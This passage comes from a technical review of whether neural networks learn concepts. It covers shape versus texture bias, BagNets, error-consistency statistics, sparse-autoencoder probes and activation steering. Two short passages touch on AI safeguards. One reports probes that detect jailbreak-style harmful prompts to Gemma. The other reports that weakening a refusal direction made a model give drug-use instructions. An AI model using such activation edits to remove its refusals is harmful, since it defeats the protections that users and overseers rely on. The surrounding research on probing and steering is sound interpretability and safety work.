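| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%. On ordinary photographs, its top five guesses included the right label 82.6% of the time. The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right label in its top five for only 16.4% of the repainted images.

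The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on its training data. Texture bias is evidence against the claim that networks recognise objects mainly by assembling their shapes, but not against intermediate concepts in general, because a texture such as fur is also a recurring property of the world and a network can learn a feature for it.

The experiment also had flaws that exaggerated the difference between networks and people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so the texture filled much more of each image than the shape did. The supposed texture often included pieces of outline, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also illustrates. People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories,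 which may have encouraged them to think about shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut images into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, smoothed away fine texture while keeping the main edges, or removed the colour. The table gives accuracy on the changed images as a share of accuracy on the originals:

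| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that older convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part, and have no built-in preference for texture. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. By their own measurements, the smoothing left about half of the fine detail in place, so ResNet-50's loss of a fifth of its accuracy is not negligible. Shuffling small tiles also breaks up textures and adds false edges where the tiles meet.

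The last row covers a newer model, CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images and came within about three percentage points of people on every test. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks, and that shape bias increases with the strength of adversarial training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape-based recognition in networks whose training images imitate the development of human sight. A strong texture bias now looks like a result of how engineers trained networks in the 2010s, although some compact convolutional designs still fail badly when small tiles are shuffled.

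### Adding up evidence from small patches

A classifier that relies on local patterns might not need to know where in the image they are. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one that has no access to this information. Their BagNet works as follows:

1. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into small overlapping patches, for example 33 pixels wide.
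2. A modified ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features from each patch, without access to the rest of the image.
3. A linear classifier turns each patch's features into a score for every class.
4. The network averages these scores over all the patches and chooses the class with the highest average.

A model that averages the evidence from separate image patches ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge explain that a picture of only five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. By contrast, the car detector in InceptionV1 responds only when the windows are above the wheels.

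BagNet's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet's test photographs when it used patches 33 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches it scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 93%, and the best classifiers of BagNet's type before deep learning had reached about 75%. A network can therefore label most of ImageNet correctly without using information about how an object's parts fit together, so a high score is poor evidence that it has learned how they do.

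The arrangement matters more when texture doesn't help. On the repainted version of ImageNet, a BagNet with 33-pixel patches scored 48.9% after training on such images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. The ResNet can evidently learn to combine information over longer distances when the task requires it.

Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that ordinary networks work like BagNets. The class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.88. When they scrambled images to keep local patterns but destroy the overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They then covered separate pieces of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the individual effects add up exactly to the combined effect if the pieces are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for pieces more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper networks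 such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

The people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the image was cut into nine tiles and shuffled, presumably because they could recognise a dog from its head wherever the head was. Indifference to arrangement therefore does not show that a system lacks concepts. ResNet-50's accuracy fell sharply with 36 tiles, but it could still be classifying images by adding up evidence from small patches, as a BagNet does. Those tiles are only about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel patch would straddle a false edge, and a BagNet would have trouble too.

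BagNets combine elements of both accounts. Their last two steps are a shallow classifier, but it weighs features that a deep network learned from data, and it uses the same features for all 1,000 classes. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and typewriters by their keys. A network can therefore learn features for parts and still classify images only by adding up the evidence from those features.

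These features also explain some of the mistakes. BagNets recognise book jackets mainly by the writing on them, so they confuse book jackets with other things that have writing, such as T-shirts and websites. Both a BagNet and VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a miniskirt "book jacket", apparently because it contained large letters. One would expect these mistakes if a learned feature for writing leads the networks to choose "book jacket", whatever object the writing is on.

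### The fish and the fingers

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with what the label means. Brendel and Bethge found an example in the tench, a freshwater fish that is one of ImageNet's classes. BagNets often identified it by fingers in front of a greenish background. The photographs typically show someone holding up the fish, so fingers are good evidence for the label.

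Ordinary testing does not reveal that the classifier relies on fingers to recognize a tench, because the test photographs come from the same source and also show hands. The classifier should do worse on a photograph of a tench in a river with no fingers in view. The network that detected lipstick largely from the area around the eyes had a similar weakness.

A network that relies on a shortcut can still have learned concepts. In this case, the network learned a feature for fingers although none of its training labels required one. That feature tracks a real part of the world and affects the answer, but the network wrongly treats fingers as evidence of a fish. Finding a shortcut is therefore evidence that a network has learned the wrong feature for a task.

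### Measuring agreement on mistakes

Individual mistakes are anecdotes, so researchers also need a way to compare whole sets of them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. They give two classifiers the same images and count how often both are right or both are wrong. This observed agreement is high for any two accurate classifiers, so they correct it for the agreement that chance would produce:

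κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the classifiers have accuracies p and q, and their errors are independent, the chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose one classifier is right on 80 of 100 images and another on 90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 80 images, then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Both are then wrong on five images, rather than the two expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

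Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can go. Even if all ten of the better classifier's errors were among the other's 20, κ would be only 0.62. If one classifier made no errors, κ would be 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's consistency with people must therefore approach zero as its accuracy on difficult images approaches 100%. A very accurate model may have a low κ only because it makes few mistakes.

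A high κ also does not prove that two systems use the same strategy. Similar errors are necessary for that but not sufficient, as the XOR classifiers with identical outputs show. Geirhos and colleagues compare classifiers to sorting programs, which can produce identical lists by different procedures.

### Why networks share mistakes

On images with conflicting shape and texture, the mean κ between pairs of people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.080 between the much older AlexNet and people. The κ between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, was much higher, at 0.711. CORnet-S agreed with people no better than ResNet-50 did. The highest value for any two networks was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of a different design.

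In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks share mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, changing the training data should reduce agreement more than changing the design, unless the new design is too restricted to use the same cues. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks on five kinds of image:

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflict |
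|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| A vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The results mostly fit the prediction. New training data reduced agreement more than a new design did, except on silhouettes, where the two made little difference. The last row also shows that ResNet-50 does more than add up evidence from tiny patches, though a BagNet with 33-pixel patches would have been a fairer comparison.

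This agreement bears on the main dispute because sketches and silhouettes are very different from the ordinary photographs that make up most of ImageNet, and so from what most of these networks saw in training. If a network had only fitted a boundary to its training images, its answers on other kinds of images would depend on how that boundary happened to extend to them, and we might expect networks of different designs to disagree. The high κ values suggest that the networks use similar features. However, boundaries fitted to similar data can also extend in similar ways. For example, two logistic regressions trained on different sets of 3s and 7s learned similar weights, though they have no intermediate features. The κ values can therefore show that the networks have something in common, but not that it is a hierarchy of parts.

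### Networks and people since 2021

Agreement between networks and people has increased, but unevenly. Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image. CLIP had the highest average κ with people, 0.281, compared with 0.208 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, scored 0.169. On sketches, the errors of a few networks trained on very large datasets matched people's errors almost as closely as another person's would. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduced a harder set of distorted images, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45.

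Image difficulty explains part of the unevenness. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted images by how much the distortion reduced human accuracy. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. On harder ones, vision transformers agreed more, and for heavily blurred or noisy images the κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. Models trained on images and text agreed with people most consistently, but people still agreed with one another more than with any of the models.

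In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested newer models and found some that match people, at least on one task. They gave 80 black silhouettes to 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and compared the answers with those of ten people. The people were right 71.9% of the time, and their average κ with one another was 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four agreed with people at least that closely, and the strongest scored between 0.54 and 0.59. The other 30 typically reached 78% of the human level.

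These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who tested older models on a wider range of distortions. Silhouettes contain no texture, so models and people can recognise them only by their outlines. With 80 images the estimates are rough, and agreement between people varied widely, with κ for individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. κ also depends only on whether each answer is right, so two systems count as agreeing if one mistakes a bear for a dog and the other mistakes it for a truck. Xu and colleagues therefore measured separately how often people and models gave the same wrong label, and in moderately difficult conditions several models came close to the human level.

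High agreement with people suggests that a network misclassifies images for some of the same reasons that people do. This is more useful evidence than low agreement, which does not show that a network lacks intermediate concepts, since its concepts may differ from people's.

### Natural Jammers

Writing and fingers are simple, portable cues. Each counts towards a particular label, and it should do so in almost any image that contains it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, studied mistakes that do not seem to work this way. They ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through pairs of networks of the same design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. For one pair of ResNet-50 networks the counts were:

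| | Adversarially trained network right | Adversarially trained network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

These counts give a κ of about 0.64, so the two networks make many of the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use the term "jammed" for the 2,140 images (4.3%) that only the adversarially trained network got right, because they believe that non-robust features in the fine detail point to the wrong label and override the visible evidence. The share of jammed images was between 4.3% and 5.0% in their main comparisons, which covered three designs and two forms of adversarial training.

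To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed the fine detail from the jammed images. The standard ResNet-50 then labelled 31.8% of them correctly. Next they combined the fine detail from a jammed image with the coarse structure of an image that both networks had labelled correctly. The combined image received the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, hardly more than the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 labels at random. The procedure itself did not remove the wrong labels, because jammed images that were taken apart and put back together kept theirs 99.9% of the time.

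If the fine detail contained a strong cue for the wrong label, as large letters are for "book jacket", it should have misled the network in its new setting too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of its original image. If so, a list of patterns and the labels they make more likely could not explain these mistakes, because a pattern's effect would depend on the rest of the picture.

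The experiment rules out strong portable cues, but weak ones could produce the same results. Suppose the coarse structure of a dog photograph gives "dog" a score of 5 and "fox" 4.5, and the fine detail adds 1 to "fox". The network labels the photograph "fox", and removing the detail corrects it. Pasting the same detail onto a photograph that scores 9 for "car" and 2 for "fox" raises the "fox" score to 3, so the label is still "car". The detail has the same effect on the score in both images, but it changes the label only where the scores were nearly tied. Measuring how much the pasted detail raises the score of the wrong label would distinguish a weak portable cue from one that depends on its surroundings.

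A feature could depend on the alignment of coarse and fine image components and still be meaningful. A sharp edge consists of coarse and fine components that line up. Pasting only the fine component of a wheel's rim onto another picture would add a faint outline without the rest of the wheel, and a good wheel detector might not respond to it.

The 31.8% recovery is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The standard network is wrong on every jammed image by definition, so any alteration that changes its answers can only improve its score on them. The same filter lowered the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both networks had labelled correctly. Repeating the test with two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights would show how much recovery to expect without adversarial training.

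The set of jammed images also changes easily. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the set and added 873 others. When two networks had different designs, the images jammed for both were usually less than 15% of those jammed for either. Both results would be expected if many of these images lay close to a decision surface, where a small shift in the picture is enough to change the label, and each network placed that surface slightly differently.

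Superposition is another possible explanation. Interference from the same fine detail could cause a detector to make an error in one image but not in another, depending on which other features are active. Zhang and colleagues compared only inputs and answers. Recording which internal features change when the fine detail is removed would help show whether learned features are interfering with one another or the image is just near a decision boundary.

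## What each account implies for explaining a network's behaviour

If a network contains intermediate concepts, engineers can explain a mistake by finding the feature that caused it. A network that has only fitted a decision surface has no such feature, so engineers can only describe where the surface lies and which training examples shaped it. The two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions about where the network will fail next.

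### One mistake explained twice

Take the photograph of a lettered miniskirt that two classifiers labelled "book jacket". Suppose a network gives such a photograph a score of 6 for "book jacket" and 5 for "miniskirt", and that researchers have found features for writing, straight edges and cloth inside it. They switch off one feature at a time and record the scores (the numbers are invented):

| Feature switched off | "Book jacket" | "Miniskirt" | Label |
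|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.0 | Book jacket |
| Writing | 4.0 | 5.0 | Miniskirt |
| Straight edges | 5.7 | 5.0 | Book jacket |
| Cloth | 6.2 | 2.5 | Book jacket |

Only switching off the writing feature corrects the label, so the explanation is that the network treats writing as evidence of a book jacket. If so, adding the same letters to an image of a curtain or a cake should raise its "book jacket" score, and a miniskirt without writing should get the right label.

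This explanation can mislead if the feature has the wrong name. The feature might respond to any bold marks, in which case a striped skirt would cause the same mistake. Switching off one feature may also disturb others that overlap with it, or produce activity that no real image would cause.

An explanation in terms of the decision surface starts with distance. Let m(x) be the "book jacket" score minus the "miniskirt" score, which is 1 here. If the boundary is nearly flat around the image, then

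distance to the boundary ≈ m(x) / |∇m(x)|

where ∇m(x) lists how fast the difference changes with each pixel value, and |∇m(x)| is the length of that list. The shortest way to the boundary is to move against the gradient. If the length is 4, the distance is 0.25. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, that is less than 0.001 per value, which nobody could see. The researchers would then list the most similar training images and the ones that affected the score most.

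If this explanation is right, a small change in the right direction will correct the label, and retraining with more images of lettered miniskirts will probably move the decision boundary. The explanation gives no reason to expect errors on images of curtains.

The distance to the decision boundary can also mislead. Szegedy and colleagues found tiny changes that fooled a network on every image they tested, so being close to the boundary does not distinguish this photograph from ones the network gets right. The list of similar training images depends on how the researchers measure similarity. If they compare pixels, they may get pictures with the same background. Comparing activity in the last hidden layer usually gives more sensible matches, but that activity consists of features the network has learned, so the explanation relies on those features without identifying them.

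### Tools for describing the surface

Four kinds of tool suit this second approach, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

An input gradient shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would change a score. People often display it as a saliency map, which is meant to highlight the pixels that matter most. The map can miss important pixels because a tiny change can have a very different effect from a large one. Suppose the "book jacket" score rises with the amount of writing until letters cover a tenth of the picture, and then levels off. If letters cover a third of the picture, the gradient for the amount of writing is zero, even though removing all the letters would change the label. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott,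 2025) describes a more serious problem found in a 2020 study. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned.

A local linear approximation covers random parts of the image, records the network's scores, and fits a shallow model in which each visible part adds a fixed amount. It assumes that the parts contribute separately. Take again the network that scored 0 for "car" with everything covered, 1 with only the wheels visible, 2 with only the windows and 7 with both. The best linear fit is

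−1 + 3 × (wheels visible) + 4 × (windows visible)

which is wrong by 1 in all four cases. It suggests that wheels alone are worth 3 points, when most of their effect depends on the windows. The method also assumes that the network treats partly covered pictures much as it treats ordinary ones.

Influence functions estimate how a score would change if one training example were missing. Retraining the network without each example in turn would take far too long, so the estimate uses the formula

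change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, L(z) is the error on the example z that researchers want to remove, the gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the tangent kernel's comparison of two gradients, multiplied by the example's error derivative and by 1/n. In a simple case, a model's only weight is the average of five numbers that add up to 20. If one of the numbers is 10, removing it lowers the average by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. With half the squared error as L, the formula gives a drop of 1.2, and it becomes more accurate as n grows. The formula assumes that training reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface and that removing one example moves the weights only slightly. A large network usually has many directions in which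 its weights can change without affecting the error, so H has no inverse and engineers have to use an approximation in place of H⁻¹.

Behavioural testing needs no access to the weights. For example, engineers can paste letters onto 300 pictures of clothes, curtains and furniture and count the network's mistakes. If there are none, they can be 95% confident that the network fails on fewer than 1% of such pictures. This assumes that future inputs will resemble the test pictures. The test works equally well whether or not the network has intermediate concepts, but someone must first think to check whether letters cause mistakes.

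### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Internal features should be useful for more than giving a convincing explanation of one image. Three studies from early 2025 used sparse autoencoders to test this.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from automatically written descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. The first task was to detect whether a passage contained a concept. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second task was steering, which meant changing the model's activity to make it write about the concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept,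 following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
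| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The autoencoders did badly partly because their features were chosen using descriptions. When Wu and colleagues chose the features using labelled examples instead, detection improved to about the level of counting words, but steering did not improve. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept may have little effect on what the model writes. Two gradient methods detected concepts less well than chance, scoring 0.426 (integrated gradients) and 0.246 (the gradient multiplied by the input). However, these methods are usually used to explain a single answer, which is a different task from detecting a concept across many passages.

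Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether autoencoder features help train better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data, then applied it to new test data. They then repeated this with a sixth option, probes built on up to 128 autoencoder features.

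With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance did not improve when there were as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some of the training labels were wrong, the autoencoder did no better on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, for example in language, logistic regression usually did better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong baseline.

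One of their experiments does show that named features can be useful. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024. Similar pruning helped on a second task, but a third seemed to need all eight features.

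In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of more practical importance, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with text added to get round the model's safeguards. They tested the probes on different datasets with new tricks, including harmless requests that contained alarming text, such as a request to repeat a prompt in capitals. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this new data. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training data but did worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

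The autoencoders had also lost information. When a linear probe used their reconstruction of the activity, its AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the new data. The autoencoders were still useful for checking the dataset. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other giveaways before the main test, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoders. The team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, though it did not call them useless.

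The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that such tests do not measure how well an autoencoder has decomposed a model's activity. Even with a perfect list of features, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model might have its own concept of "harmful", slightly different from the one the dataset's creators had in mind. A linear probe trained on their labels would learn the creators' concept, while the autoencoder might have found the model's. A fairer test of the autoencoder would be to predict whether the model would refuse a request.

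### What results from 2026 change

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited *AxBench* and replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features scored about as well for several forums as LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in the original study, but still did not match prompting.

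One of their filters selected features likely to affect the output. Removing this filter made little difference, so features that responded to a topic generally also made the model write about it. This is better evidence that autoencoder features can be causal than the original benchmark gave. But 50 matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features are weak evidence about a typical feature. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so not all of the gain came from finding better features.

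Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, suggest why both probes and autoencoders can fail on new combinations of concepts. A model may store every concept as a direction, but because the directions overlap, a linear method, which applies a single weighting to the activations, may not recover them all. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that a linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in a typical language model, while a suitable non-linear method needs about 920.

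They tested this on artificial data with known concepts. When they supplied the correct dictionary, a method that ran a new search on each input for the best few features recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. With a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, the same search fell short because many of the directions were wrong. On activity from Gemma-2-2B, searching separately on each input with a dictionary learned in a different way beat one common kind of autoencoder on all eight datasets. The negative results of 2025 may therefore partly reflect poor dictionaries, and they are weak evidence that the models lack concepts. They are still a good reason not to trust an explanation just because an autoencoder produced it.

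### Steering with recursive feature machines

Researchers can also look for a concept they have chosen in advance. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) did this with recursive feature machines, the kernel machines that learn which directions in their input matter. At each layer of a language model, they trained a machine to tell from the activations whether a prompt contained the concept, then took the most important direction from the matrix it had learned. To steer the model, they added a multiple of that layer's direction to the activations at every layer. To detect the concept, they measured the activations along these directions at all layers and trained a final classifier on the measurements.

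On one test of spotting false statements by language models, a detector that applied recursive feature machines to Llama-3.1-8B's activations was 93.8% accurate, while GPT-4o, given only a prompt, scored 65.2%. Replacing the recursive feature machines with logistic regression still gave 93.5%, so most of the success came from Llama's activations and from combining the layers. On a second test the figures were 68.4% and 61.4%, each with a margin of about four points.

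*Science* published a later version of the work in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers steered models towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. Finding a direction took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. MIT News quotes researcher Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan as saying that models have these concepts in them but do not actively expose them all.

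If adding a direction makes a model write like Shakespeare, the direction can affect the output, but the model may not use it when it answers an ordinary question. Removing or weakening a direction gives better evidence of whether the model normally uses it. When the researchers weakened the direction for refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine, which suggests that its normal refusals depended on that direction.

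The method combines both accounts because a kernel machine draws a decision surface in a space of features that the language model learned. Drawing the same surface through the raw text would be much harder.

### Whether a list of features could explain a network

Lewis Smith, one of the DeepMind researchers, had already questioned the search for features in his August 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way. If the strong claim were true, and each direction had one meaning that people can understand, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely.

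Smith first objects that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of all the breeds. A model might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, but a larger dictionary could list all nine combinations without showing how the model builds them. Some directions may also have no meaning outside the network. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter matches nothing in the input or output, so a search through example texts would not reveal what it does.

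The deeper objection is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose one move over another by searching thousands of positions, and the reason for the choice may not be stored anywhere in the program. The arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models are a partial example, because the ability to subtract comes only from many rules working together.

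Smith concludes that looking for features can show that a network represents something, but cannot guarantee that researchers have found everything that matters. In a later note on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better than "could be wrong" in the title.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that trying to reverse-engineer networks is a mistake. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but a person can only grasp a short explanation, which must leave out the unusual cases that are often the dangerous ones. They also list five methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and note that models often keep most of their abilities after researchers remove whole layers. They recommend representation engineering, which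 works with patterns of activity across many units.

The argument about size rules out a short description of everything a network does, but explaining why it mislabelled one miniskirt requires much less. The track record of the five methods is also less one-sided than it looks, because one of them, saliency maps, describes the slope of the decision surface and does not identify internal concepts. A network that still performs well overall after a part is removed may have lost the ability to recognise one class, so the part may still be important.

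Their alternative also analyses a network's insides, and it does not always work better. *AxBench* tested linear artificial tomography, a method from the original work on representation engineering. It scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, while the autoencoders scored 0.695 and 0.165. Other methods that use patterns across many units did much better, so how researchers find the direction seems to matter more than whether they use single features or broad patterns.

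Replying to the DeepMind results, Marks defended a more modest aim than a complete list. Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. The main benefit would come when no available data can separate a good reason for an answer from a bad one. In one example, a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies, but gender and profession always go together in the training data, so ordinary retraining cannot make the classifier rely on one rather than the other. A researcher who can recognise its gender features can switch them off.

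Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task, which makes the task weaker evidence for the method. Another participant doubted that such cases arise often, since engineers could usually put the same effort into collecting better data. In this example, naming a feature could still distinguish between the two cues, which measuring the distance to a boundary cannot do because the distance would be the same for either cue.

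### Predicting failures on new kinds of input

A named feature supports predictions outside the training data only if researchers have shown that it is both causal and general. For the writing feature, the evidence might come in stages:

| What researchers have shown | What they can predict |
|---|---|
| The feature responds to letters on many kinds of object | The feature will be active on a lettered curtain, but the label may not change |
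| Switching it off corrects the miniskirt | Near copies of that photograph will cause the same mistake |
| Switching it off lowers the "book jacket" score on many kinds of object | Letters will push new objects towards "book jacket" |

The linear probes in *AxBench* illustrate the first row, since they detected concepts well but hardly affected what the model wrote. Most explanations of single images stop at the second row. Even in the third, a feature may be general only within the range that researchers tested. For example, tests on photographs of hands alone would not have shown that a vision model's direction for "two to three" often fails on handwritten digits.

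Whether a feature causes a mistake also depends on how strongly it affects the scores. The network will label a curtain with letters on it a "book jacket" only if the letters raise the "book jacket" score by more than the "curtain" score's lead. Engineers who know the feature can therefore choose which pictures to test, then use behavioural tests to measure how often the mistake occurs.

A fitted boundary supports few predictions of this kind. A Gaussian kernel machine allows a simple one. Far from all the training examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the score approaches the constant b and the machine gives every input the same default label. A deep network has no such default, and Goodfellow and colleagues found a network that confidently classified nearly all images of random noise as digits. An image's distance to the boundary and a list of similar training images do not determine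 how the network classifies inputs far from that image.

Finding no harmful feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. On artificial data, most of the sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed over 90% of the true features. If such an incomplete search finds the writing feature, engineers can test that feature on curtains and cakes, but if the search finds nothing wrong, they still have to test the network on the kinds of input it will receive.
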